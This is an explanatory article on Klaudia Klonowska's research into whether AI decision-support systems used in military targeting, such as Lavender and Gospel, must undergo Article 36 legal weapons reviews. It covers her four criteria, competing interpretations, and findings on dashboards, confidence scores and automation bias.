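# Klaudia Klonowska's research on AI decision-support systems and Article 36 weapons reviews

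## What Article 36 requires and what Klonowska asked about it

Klaudia Klonowska is a scholar of international law who studies how armed forces use AI decision-support systems, which filter data and give people information, predictions or recommendations but leave the decision to them. In 2021 Klonowska argued that states should put some of these systems through the same legal check they must give a new missile or mine. This check, usually called a weapons review, comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main rules on attacks. The Protocol is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a war may fight.

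### The duty and its possible results

Article 36 requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. In that guide, as quoted in a later post on the ICRC blog, the ICRC reads the four verbs as covering every stage of procurement, from the first concept through prototypes to the purchase of a finished product off the shelf. A ministry that buys a commercial program therefore has the same duty as one that builds its own, provided that Article 36 covers that kind of program.

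The words "some or all" mean that a review can have three outcomes, which Buchan (2026) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. If every use of the item would be unlawful, the state must not deploy it. If only some uses would be unlawful, the state must attach restrictions or conditions. If the reviewer finds no conflict with the law, the state may go ahead. The second outcome is probably the interesting one for AI. Buchan's examples of conditions are limiting a system to defence, limiting it to stable and predictable surroundings, and keeping it under direct human control throughout. If such conditions are technically impossible or don't solve the problem, the reviewer may still conclude that the system should be banned.

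A condition can be quite mundane. In an interview, University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), Klonowska gives the example of a system that fails to identify targets properly when it rains. A reviewer who knew that could approve the system for dry weather only. (A reviewer who didn't know it would approve the system without the condition, so a review is only as good as the testing behind it.)

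Three rules of IHL matter most for anything that helps to choose targets. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives such as a barracks or an ammunition store. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful and to avoid, or at least reduce, civilian harm. Article 36 also requires the review to cover every other rule of international law that binds the state.

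States can largely decide for themselves how to organise their reviews. Some have standing committees; others could convene one when needed or assign the job to a single official. Buchan thinks that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser, but doubts that the two would have the technical knowledge, or access to the right engineers, to review a complex AI system. States also tend to keep their reviews secret. According to the commentary quoted in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, other parties to the treaty can ask to be informed about a state's procedures, but this does not entitle them to read the results.

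### Who has to review, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, and Article 36 binds all of them. The United States and Israel are not parties but conduct reviews anyway, and Buchan knows of no other non-party that does. The United States treats its reviews as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has called legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not accepted that any rule obliges it to conduct them.

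Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Both the practice and the belief are hard to show for Article 36, partly because of what lawyers call the Baxter paradox: once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside whose behaviour could prove that the rule exists independently of it. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 supports the argument because it already contained a duty to review. But Buchan points out that the conduct of the few states outside the treaty carries particular weight, and the United States, which is one of them, denies that the rule is customary. Most of the states that have joined also seem not to conduct reviews at all,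 which further weakens the argument.

The ICRC has made two other arguments for a general duty. In its 2006 guide, it wrote that every state arguably has one, whether or not it is a party to Additional Protocol I, because states may not use illegal weapons and can hardly comply without checking whether theirs are legal. In 2019 it also derived the duty from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan accepts the second argument, but only as support for a narrower duty to check an item against IHL alone before it reaches the battlefield, with no obligation to start at the research stage.

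This matters in practice for AI. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the publicly reported uses of such software and focused on three cases: Project Maven in the United States, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and Israel's war with Hamas. Article 36 does not bind the United States or Israel as a treaty. Even a convincing reading of the article would apply to their militaries only through their own policies or through one of the contested arguments above.

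Nobody seems to have a firm count of the states that conduct reviews. In October 2016 the ICRC's blog put the number at between 15 and 20, out of 174 parties at the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) described the procedures of nine states, including the United States. Buchan's 2026 figure of "fewer than 20" goes back to *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist. That figure counted only the states whose reviews outsiders had heard of, so given the secrecy, the true number could have been higher even in 2019.

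The number may also have grown since. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviews of autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the Geneva meeting, where government experts presented their national practices to one another. Unless the increase has been very large, most of the states that have accepted the duty still show no outward sign of carrying it out.

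### One target, two kinds of system

Most of the diplomatic debate about military AI has concerned autonomous weapon systems, which Nadibaidze and colleagues define as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Klonowska studies software that advises human decision-makers. The invented example below follows one target through both kinds of system to show the difference.

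An army is looking for a rocket launcher that keeps firing on its positions from somewhere near a village.

1. A drone films the roads around the village. An image-recognition model goes through the footage and labels one covered lorry as a probable launcher, with a confidence score of 0.87. (A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to an output as an estimate of how likely it is to be right.) This is advice.
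2. A second program compares the lorry's movements with intercepted radio traffic and earlier firing positions. It places the barn where the lorry now stands near the top of a list of suggested targets. This is also advice.
3. An analyst opens the footage, looks for signs that the lorry belongs to a farmer, and either drops the suggestion or passes it on. Here a person decides.
4. A planning tool estimates how many civilians are likely to be near the barn at different hours, and proposes a weapon and a time. Advice again.
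5. A commander, with a legal adviser at hand, decides whether the barn is a lawful target, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether to attack.
6. A crew fires the weapon, or calls off the strike if children walk into the yard. That choice, too, belongs to people.

The same army could instead use an autonomous weapon. An operator picks an area and a time window, then launches a drone carrying an explosive charge. The drone's camera feeds the same image-recognition model, and when the model labels the same lorry, the drone dives at it without anyone having decided to hit that lorry.

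The same model could be used in both stories. The difference is whether a person stands between its output and the explosion. That makes the distinction between the two kinds of system look important, but one might also distrust it, because the analyst and the commander in the first story are deciding about a lorry that software picked out and labelled for them. If the model missed the real launcher two streets away, nobody in the chain considered it.

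Buchan treats all of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon system because it identifies and engages incoming missiles in one continuous process. Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in its war with Hamas, are advisory. According to press reports Buchan cites, Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups and Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Human analysts then examine the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other officers decide when and how to attack. Buchan calls the distinction between systems that support decisions and systems that make them "rather crude".

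Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because it is widely used, but warn that it implies the software helps, when in many cases the software seems to weaken the user's role. They also note that armed forces have used computerised aids for decades. An older program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula, so the same input always gives the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. A lawyer can check a formula, but it is much less clear what the equivalent check would be for a model that learned from a million images.

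Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, repeats much of Article 36's wording, but as something states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. In a transcript published by the United Nations, one delegation observes that a draft paragraph largely reflects the duty in Article 36 and that some states chose not to join the Protocol, which may explain the softer verb. The group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch called its final report "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), though a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. The group's mandate covers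 weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so the programs in steps 1, 2 and 4 above fall outside it.

### Klonowska and the DILEMA project

Klonowska came to this gap through a broader project, Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence (DILEMA), based at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Berenice Boutin led the project, according to the Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, and the Dutch Research Council funded it for four years from September 2020. It focused on the "subtle ways in which AI can affect or reduce human agency", as the Asser Institute's *About the Project* puts it. The team wanted to establish why people must keep control over certain military functions, where that matters most, and how engineers could build the requirement into the technology. It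 makes sense that a DILEMA researcher would look at advisory software, because its recommendations may reduce a person's role in a decision while that person is still present, which is harder to notice than an autonomous weapon removing the person altogether.

Klonowska's paper on Article 36 appeared within the project's first year. The Asser Institute released it as a research paper and announced it on 12 April 2021 in *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems*. The final version, *Article 36* (2022), is a chapter in the 2020 volume of the Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, so citations date the work to 2020, 2021 or 2022. The paper proposes four criteria for deciding whether an item that is not a weapon needs a review. It also recommends that lawyers think of Article 36 as a review of "technologies of warfare" rather than of weapons.

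Klonowska (2022) then published a shorter version for a wider audience on the ICRC's blog on 20 January 2022. In it, she complains that international forums consider only AI in weapons and that decision aids "lack a suitable forum". The outcome in Geneva four and a half years later suggests that her complaint still holds for the expert group.

The 2021 paper works from treaty language and the positions of states. For the doctoral thesis, Klonowska instead did empirical research with Dutch and American military personnel, lawyers and engineers, according to the Asser Institute profile *Klaudia Klonowska LL.M*. The 218-page thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), examines how militaries bring AI into targeting and keep modifying it afterwards. Klonowska defended it at the University of Amsterdam on 18 March 2026. M.C. Zwanenburg and T. Marauhn supervised the thesis, with Boutin as co-supervisor,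 according to the university's notice of the defence. The university is withholding the complete text until March 2028.

Klonowska is now a postdoctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, according to Just Security's *Klaudia Klonowska*, and Managing Director of a manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, which is run by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, and the institute expects the work to continue into 2027, according to its *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The manual will be a practical guide for commanders and legal advisers and will not bind states. The National University of Singapore, one of the project's partners, lists decision-support tools among the manual's subjects in Centre for International Law's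 *AI Law and Governance*.

Researchers in this small field know one another's work. Buchan is a former senior fellow of the Lieber Institute, and Nadibaidze and colleagues thank Klonowska for comments on their drafts. Agreement among them is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among researchers with no ties to one another.

In 2021, Klonowska asked whether the duty to review "means or methods" of warfare covers software that only advises. The question arises because the Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method" of warfare. On Klonowska's account, the drafters left the terms open deliberately, so that states could not escape review by inventing tools that fell outside a definition. The drone that dives on the lorry is a weapon on any reading. The program that put the barn on a list injures no one by itself, and it would be a stretch to call it a weapon, so for Article 36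 to cover it, it would have to count as a means or method of warfare.

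## Deciding whether a decision-support system must be reviewed

The treaty does not define "means" or "method" of warfare, so a lawyer asked about the barn program has to find a definition elsewhere. Klonowska and Buchan both use one from Justin McClelland, a British Army lawyer who was then reviewing new land equipment for Britain's armed forces. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, McClelland (2003) expected little trouble in recognising a weapon but found "means or method of warfare" harder. McClelland read the two terms together to include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns it. A mine-clearance vehicle would qualify, even though it may raise no legal problem, because an army that can cross a minefield can attack where it otherwise couldn't.

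McClelland also anticipated the issue of software, since communications systems had begun to collate and analyse information as well as carry it. McClelland wanted reviewers to find out how each system worked and what the military intended to do with it, for instance whether it would analyse data about targets. Klonowska asked a similar question 18 years later.

(Klonowska and Buchan both quote McClelland's passage as a definition of "means" alone, and Klonowska credits McClelland with starting the practice of reading "means" and "methods" separately. McClelland proposed the opposite. This doesn't hurt Klonowska's argument much, because all it needs from McClelland is that Article 36 covers some equipment that is not a weapon.)

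Klonowska next draws on cyber operations. In the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to such operations, including a rule that states should review their "cyber means of warfare". The manual does not bind states, but Klonowska reports that many have followed it. Cyber tools can cause harm indirectly. For example, code sent into a power station might change a controller's settings so that a turbine runs too fast and breaks. Klonowska concludes from the treatment of such tools that Article 36 now covers items that cause harm through a chain of effects. Cyber espionage falls outside Article 36 because it only collects information.

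Klonowska then applies the idea of a causal chain to software that advises people. A program that puts a barn on a target list is also an early link in a chain that ends with an explosion, but the analyst and the commander could both still decide against attacking the barn. One might well think that their decisions break the chain. The rule on cyber tools doesn't settle the point, because once the operator has sent the code, nobody else has to agree to break the turbine.

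Klonowska replies with the idea of a "co-production of hostilities", in which operators, soldiers, commanders and software together produce a result that the people could not achieve without the software. The crew fired at the barn, but without the program perhaps nobody would have looked at it. This seems right as a description of how such strikes come about, but it would be far too broad as a legal test, since an army couldn't achieve the same results without its radios or fuel lorries either. Klonowska therefore needs the four criteria to narrow it.

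### Two versions of the four criteria

Klonowska worded the criteria differently in the 2021 abstract published by the Asser Institute and in the 2022 post on the ICRC's blog.

| What the criterion concerns | 2021 abstract | 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The item poses a challenge to the application of IHL | The item or its use risks a breach of international law |
| Decisions | It is integral to military decision-making | It is integral to military decision-making and operations |
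| Effect | It has a significant impact on military operations | It gives decision-makers actionable information |
| Fighting | It contributes to critical offensive capabilities | Its intended use is in the conduct of hostilities |

According to the abstract, an item needs a review if it meets all four criteria. Klonowska derived them from how states understand the treaty's terms, according to the later abstract of *Article 36*. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) go through the full paper criterion by criterion in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Danish defence officials. Their summary is most helpful on an item's effect, where Klonowska separates algorithms that simply present information from those that provide "actionable intelligence", for example by identifying a vehicle and tracking where it is heading. The latter may prioritise some data points over others, and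 so change a commander's decision instead of just assisting it.

The versions differ most in their treatment of systems used in fighting. In 2021 Israel used a system called Alchemist, which analysed incoming data and alerted soldiers in the field to possible attacks, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024). Such a system probably doesn't contribute to "critical offensive capabilities", so the 2021 wording would leave it out. The 2022 wording would include it, at least where soldiers use the warning to decide what to shoot at. The 2022 wording fits IHL better, because IHL defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". If a false alarm leads troops to fire on a family's car, the result is just as bad when the troops believed they were defending themselves.

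The later wording also has a drawback, because it refers to what a state intends. If a headquarters buys a commercial chatbot to draft orders and the staff begin asking it which buildings to hit, the chatbot contributes to offensive capabilities. But the ministry never intended that use, so it could say that it had nothing to review. Trabucco and Larsen's summary of the full paper combines the two ideas by requiring that the system be intended for, and capable of, producing direct or indirect effects on the battlefield, which would not require a review of the chatbot either.

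The change from IHL to international law in general has a smaller effect, but it brings the test closer to Article 36, which covers all the law that binds the state. The change could matter for systems that depend on mass surveillance. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the data collection behind decision-support systems also raises questions of human rights law.

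### Five systems under the criteria

Klonowska's post predates the reports about Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as targets. According to press reports that Buchan cites, Lavender marks even low-ranking suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the army often uses it with Where's Daddy?, a program that tracks people to their homes.

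The Israeli military disputes part of this. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It has been more open about other tools. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Tal Mimran, Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco note that several officials have acknowledged using AI to support targeting. They add that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations and that a commander must authorise every target.

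The table applies the criteria to these two systems and three simpler ones. Klonowska's post deals with video feeds and facial recognition; the other rows extend the same reasoning.

| System | Risk to compliance with the law | Integral to decisions | Actionable information | Role in the fighting | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video feed | Low | Often | No, it only displays | Yes, if it supports strikes | No |
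| Navigation aid | Low | Often | Gives positions, not targets | Supports movement | No |
| Facial recognition that recommends targets | High, it can misidentify people | Yes, if operators depend on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lavender, as reported | High, it can mark civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gospel, as reported | High, it can mark civilian buildings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A drone crew can't strike without the video feed, so the feed is integral to the decision and a co-producer of the result in Klonowska's sense. It falls outside review mainly because it displays information without interpreting it. That could easily change. If the maker adds a feature that draws a red box around every armed person, the feed becomes target-recognition software.

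The military's account of Lavender matters for the same reason. A database that only stores what analysts enter would be closer to the video feed. But Klonowska counts any item that "interprets, translates, or filters information" before people see it, and a tool that cross-references sources to build a picture of who belongs to an armed group seems to do at least some of that. So Lavender probably needs a review whether the military's or the press's account is right, though the reviewer would be examining a much simpler system if the military is right.

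### Problems with the criteria

Under the criterion about law, Klonowska asks only whether there is a risk that a system would lead to unlawful attacks, which a lawyer can estimate from the type of system. This avoids circularity, since the purpose of a review is to find out whether the system would lead to such attacks. But the criterion excludes very little, because almost any AI system used for targeting has the features that Klonowska treats as sources of the risk. Trabucco and Larsen report that she identifies three such features in present-day AI: the difficulty of legal interpretation, the complexity of battlefields, and technical limitations such as biased data.

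This criterion also creates an exemption that Article 36 lacks. A state must review a new rifle even if everyone expects it to pass. McClelland thought that Article 36 covered a mine-clearance vehicle even though the vehicle might be legally uncontroversial. Under the 2021 abstract, which requires all four criteria, the same vehicle would be exempt because it poses no challenge to the law. The 2022 post is ambiguous. At one point, Klonowska still applies the remaining criteria to items that are "capable of fully complying" with the law, but the closing summary again makes the risk of a breach a condition. The first reading is more generous and better, and it implies that the criterion could probably be dropped, since the other three would still determine which systems need review.

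The terms "integral" and "significant" have no threshold. It is unclear whether a program is integral if analysts consult it for one target in ten, or if they could do without it but would need three more weeks. Mimran and colleagues report that an Israeli tool takes seconds to suggest targets that would once have occupied numerous analysts for several weeks. Analysts could in theory still do the work by hand, but not fast enough for an army that wants hundreds of targets during a short operation. The tool is therefore integral to that way of fighting, even if the army could do without it for any one strike.

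Klonowska's example of a facial recognition algorithm that tends to misidentify certain women shows that the need for review depends on use as well as on the software. Klonowska seems willing to accept an army running the algorithm alongside operations so that it improves with time. Building it into targeting decisions would be "highly problematic". This distinction makes sense, but it is hard to apply in a review that should start while the system is still under development. A tool that begins as one source among many can become the one everybody relies on, and a reviewer has to predict that before staff have used it.

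Some vagueness is normal in this field. No number defines "excessive" civilian harm, and McClelland's "direct impact" is hardly more exact than "significant". Here, though, the state uses the vague terms to decide, normally in secret, whether it must conduct a review, and it can avoid one by deciding that it needn't. To use Klonowska's criteria seriously, a ministry would need to add worked examples, or a presumption that any system that names or ranks targets requires a review.

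### A shorter route to the same result

Buchan reaches much the same conclusion without using the criteria. Buchan argues that if means of warfare are items that directly affect a force's offensive capability, Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel qualify because they help people identify enemy forces and structures, even though humans make the final decision. A surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process", according to a 2017 SIPRI report that Buchan relies on and Klonowska also quotes. Programs that map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate do not need one.

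This is simpler, and it is probably all a reviewer needs for most real systems. But it depends heavily on the word "direct", and Gospel affects an attack through analysts, intelligence officers and the people who plan the strike. Klonowska at least admits that the influence is indirect and tries to explain why it should count anyway. The exclusion of navigation aids is also hard to reconcile with the mine-clearance vehicle, since a device that guides a bomber to its target seems to contribute to an attack at least as directly as a vehicle that opens a road.

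In a footnote, Buchan reads Klonowska as implying that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but ultimately relying on the point that they are at least methods. According to Blanchard and Bruun's summary of its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC classifies decision-support systems built into weapon platforms as means, and those that influence how forces use weapons as methods. Gospel would therefore be a method under the ICRC's classification, although Buchan would call it a means.

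All three would require a review, but the label could affect what the reviewer examines. If Gospel is a means, the reviewer would naturally examine the software, whereas if it is a method, the review would cover how the army chooses targets, including how many suggestions an analyst must check in an hour and who may approve them. But Buchan, following the Netherlands and Switzerland, takes "method" to mean the structural use of a weapon or means, and excludes the particular tactics and procedures of troops. An informal habit of approving suggestions after a quick glance might therefore fall outside the review, even though it could determine whether the system is safe to use.

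### The case for reviewing only weapons

The United States reviews "weapons or weapon systems" and, according to Buchan, does not review means or methods more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage, which would clearly exclude Lavender and Gospel. The United States is not a party to the treaty and so is not bound by Article 36, but some scholars read the article almost as narrowly. Demeyere and Ruys's *Means and Methods of Warfare* describes a consensus that "means" refers to weapons and the systems that launch or deliver them. Given the ICRC's and Buchan's positions, "consensus" is too strong, but the narrow reading is respectable. Jevglevskaja's *Interpreting Article 36* (2021) takes a middle position and includes technology that is designed to trigger damage or injury, or that forces use to do so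 in certain circumstances.

The narrow view has considerable merit. It gives officials a line they can apply, and it spares the few people who conduct reviews from having to assess large amounts of office software. Every strike remains regulated, because a commander must take feasible steps to verify the target whether the suggestion came from Gospel, an informer or a map. The treaty's wording also supports Klonowska's side less than it seems to. Her side can argue that "means" would be redundant if it only repeated "weapon", but Demeyere and Ruys give the word a separate meaning by applying it to launchers and delivery systems.

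Even so, checks on individual strikes are a poor substitute for a review when software produces suggestions in bulk. If a model wrongly labels one barn in twenty as a launch site, an analyst who sees a handful of barns may catch some of the errors, but only someone who tests the model on a large sample will discover the error rate. A review before deployment is an obvious time to run that test. This doesn't prove that Article 36 requires such a review, but it is the best reason to prefer the wider reading where the text allows both.

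Whether software must be reviewed depends largely on whether it is connected to a weapon. In a 2017 working paper for the Geneva expert group, the Netherlands and Switzerland said that a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system must be considered in the review of that system. Even a state with a narrow review policy might therefore have to examine some advisory software. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to engage to an operator in manual mode and engages the selected target itself in "auto-fire" mode. They conclude that the same system can be advisory or autonomous depending on its configuration, rules of engagement and command. A reviewer who examined only the manual mode would miss the system's ability to engage targets itself. The dispute over scope concerns separate programs such as Lavender and Gospel,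 which pass their results to people.

### Where states and the UN talks stand

Few states have taken a clear position on decision-support systems. Denmark's 2016 military manual requires reviews of weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems, which matches Demeyere and Ruys's reading. The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote in their 2017 paper that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, is "up for debate". In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found that autonomous weapons clearly require a review, but that it is less clear whether decision-support systems do, and that states and experts had yet to address the question systematically. Trabucco and Larsen also found no global consensus.

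The Geneva expert group, which finished its work in September 2026, could not fill the gap because advisory software fell outside its mandate. The Ploughshares Monitor suggested in 2024 that states could in theory extend the group's discussions to systems like Gospel if these count as means of warfare, but it doubted that a forum that works by consensus could agree to do so. Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision-support systems to talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for them, or address them only within wider discussions of military AI. The last option is the easiest to agree on, but it is also the least likely to produce a rule about who must review what.

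A defence ministry could act without deciding whether Article 36 requires a review. Trabucco and Larsen object that Klonowska overlooks procurement, where new AI systems already go through extensive testing, and they suggest adding a legal review designed for AI that is not part of a weapon. Trabucco also argued in 2024, with three others, that Gospel should undergo a legal review, so the two proposals are presumably compatible. Trabucco and Larsen concede that without a formal weapons review a system may not face the same scrutiny under IHL. Procurement tests check whether a product meets the buyer's specification. If the specification requires the software to find launchers quickly but doesn't cover barns full of hay, the software can pass every test and still flag a hay barn to an analyst as a possible launcher site.

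## Assessing how a system shapes its users' decisions

The obvious reply to the hay barn problem is that an analyst will check the barn before anyone fires. If the analyst sees hay and drops the suggestion, the army has lost a few minutes. If the analyst passes it on and the commander approves a strike, IHL already governs that decision, so on this view the software needs no scrutiny of its own. Mimran and Dahan defend Israel's systems this way. According to Klonowska's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024), they describe the software as only the first step in gathering intelligence, after which operational, legal and intelligence authorities examine each target separately.

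Klonowska's doctoral thesis in effect answers this objection. She doesn't deny that people make the decision, but the software affects which targets they see, how certain they feel and how much time they have. A reviewer who took the human check for granted would miss these effects.

### The evidence behind the thesis

In part of the thesis, Klonowska interprets the existing rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. She concludes that AI has mixed effects on compliance with these rules, depending on context. Because legal interpretation alone can't show how AI changes decisions, she also used interviews and field observations. The front matter released by the University of Amsterdam lists 16 interviews between January 2022 and August 2024, mostly with Dutch, American and NATO practitioners. The interviewees include the commander of the US Navy's Task Force 59, the head of West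 Point's law department and the chief of data science at a NATO agency. Eight interviewees are anonymous.

The full text is still under embargo at the University of Amsterdam, so this account relies on the executive summary, the table of contents, and Klonowska's articles and interviews. These sources show her conclusions much more clearly than how many interviewees supported each one. Sixteen interviews can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is. The list of interviewees includes no Israeli or Ukrainian officials, so her account of Gaza depends on press reports and other people's commentary.

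The evidence is also more than two years old, and use has spread since. NATO's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to integrate data, has reached full operational capability, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft reports that US Central Command credited AI-assisted systems for the pace of its war with Iran, in which it said it had struck more than a thousand targets within 24 hours. Klonowska's finding that militaries adopt AI slowly and with difficulty may therefore be out of date. Her remark to the University of Amsterdam in March 2026 that "these systems are not advanced; the aspirations are" may be too, because AI has improved a great deal even since then. The four findings below should remain valid for longer because they concern how people use outputs that are sometimes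 wrong. A more accurate model could even make some of the problems worse if users stop checking its outputs.

### How developers' choices become "reasonable"

IHL leaves commanders a margin of discretion, and courts ask whether a reasonable commander could have decided the same way with the information available at the time. Lawyers usually connect this standard with the commander's training, experience and good faith. In the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), Klonowska argues that reasonableness also depends on tools, procedures and the people who design them.

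Engineers building a system to find members of an armed group must choose whose data to label as a member's, and the model learns from those labels which patterns to associate with membership. They also decide whether 90 percent accuracy in testing is good enough. If a commander acts on the system's list, an investigator may later ask whether the commander acted reasonably given that list. By then, the engineers' choices are part of the facts against which the investigator judges the commander. Klonowska concludes that attempts to program reasonableness into software shift authority towards its designers and don't make decisions objective.

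*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from features that only correlate with being one. According to press reports that Wolf cites, the features Israel used included changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Many people might do either for innocent reasons, so someone has to decide how much such features should count, and that person may be an engineer whom the commander never meets.

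Klonowska more or less concedes a possible objection, that informers and intelligence officers have always shaped what commanders think is reasonable. She writes that reasonableness has arguably never come from the commander's mind alone. Decision-support software probably differs only in degree, but the difference matters to a reviewer because a bad label can affect every list the software produces, while an intelligence officer's bad assumption may spoil a few reports.

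### What the dashboard leaves out

Militaries often want to combine many streams of data on one screen, which suppliers call a "single pane of glass". Klonowska studied this idea through Task Force 59. The unit was created to speed up the adoption of data- and AI-driven technologies, according to its former chief strategy officer's introduction in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*.

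The information on a user's screen has already gone through a long process of selection. Sensors leave gaps because satellites pass over only at intervals, drones land to recharge, and heavy rain spoils sound recordings. Software then filters what the sensors collect. It may search thousands of photographs and show analysts only the few in which it detected a missile vehicle, or flag ships that leave the usual routes. Klonowska concludes that dashboards shape what users know as well as what they see, because they determine what seems to deserve attention. The single screen also hides how many private companies' systems feed it, which makes errors hard to trace.

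This part of the thesis most weakens the objection about human decisions. Psychologists call over-reliance on machines automation bias, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point and the general public, distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad advice, for example when an analyst accepts that the farmer's lorry is a launcher. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no alert came, which is how the analyst misses the real launcher two streets away. Checking every suggestion carefully would catch the first error but not the second, because the system gave no suggestion to check.

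Users can miss important information without a dashboard too. The Small Wars Journal's *C-UAS Operations* (2026) describes an operator defending against drones who loses track of the situation while switching between windows on several monitors, and argues that such operators need a single combined display. A reviewer could therefore compare what users miss with the dashboard against what they miss without it.

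### Confidence scores and legal doubt

In the Asser Institute's *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare* (2025), Klonowska explains that a lawyer might take "confidence" to mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas a model's confidence score is only a statistical estimate. She found that militaries struggle to implement and interpret these scores, and that the scores often frustrate users.

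Militaries have experimented with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often. The software might, for instance, show only outputs that score 0.8 or higher. This makes the screen easier to use, but whoever sets the threshold also decides how much doubt is acceptable, and the analyst may never see the doubtful cases. Klonowska warns that a score can't replace a decision-maker's doubt or show that an attack is lawful unless one understands how the system performs where the army is using it.

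The share of flagged vehicles that are actually military depends heavily on where the software is used. In an invented example, an army's software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 vehicles. Only 90 of the 288 flagged vehicles, or 31%, are therefore military. The table shows the same software, with the same two error rates, in three settings.

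| Setting (all invented) | Military vehicles among 10,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half military | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| Road near the front | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Same road after most units leave | 20 | 18 | about 200 | 8% |

The software is the same in each row. An engineer who tuned the confidence scores on the test set could in good faith give the flags very high scores, and most of those flags would still be wrong on the road. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because the software classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly on the road near the front, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

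Raising the threshold would reduce false flags, but the system would miss more military vehicles. Suppose a stricter setting finds 60 of the 100 military vehicles and wrongly flags 20 civilian ones. Three quarters of the flags are now correct, but the army misses 40 military vehicles instead of 10. Wolf describes the same dilemma and treats it as a decision for commanders, who must weigh the risk to civilians against the military disadvantage of missing targets. Klonowska's findings suggest that in practice commanders may receive the setting as a technical default.

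(Wolf uses "rate of false positives" both for the share of civilians whom a system wrongly flags and for the share of flags that are wrong. In the example these are 2% and 69%, so a reviewer should ask a supplier which one it means.)

### Less time and more trust

Checking the 288 flags would also take one analyst 24 hours at five minutes each, or 96 minutes at 20 seconds each. A source told +972 Magazine that 20 seconds was the time spent on some targets early in the war in Gaza. When Klonowska wrote about the figure in June 2024, the Israeli military had not disclosed how long its checks took.

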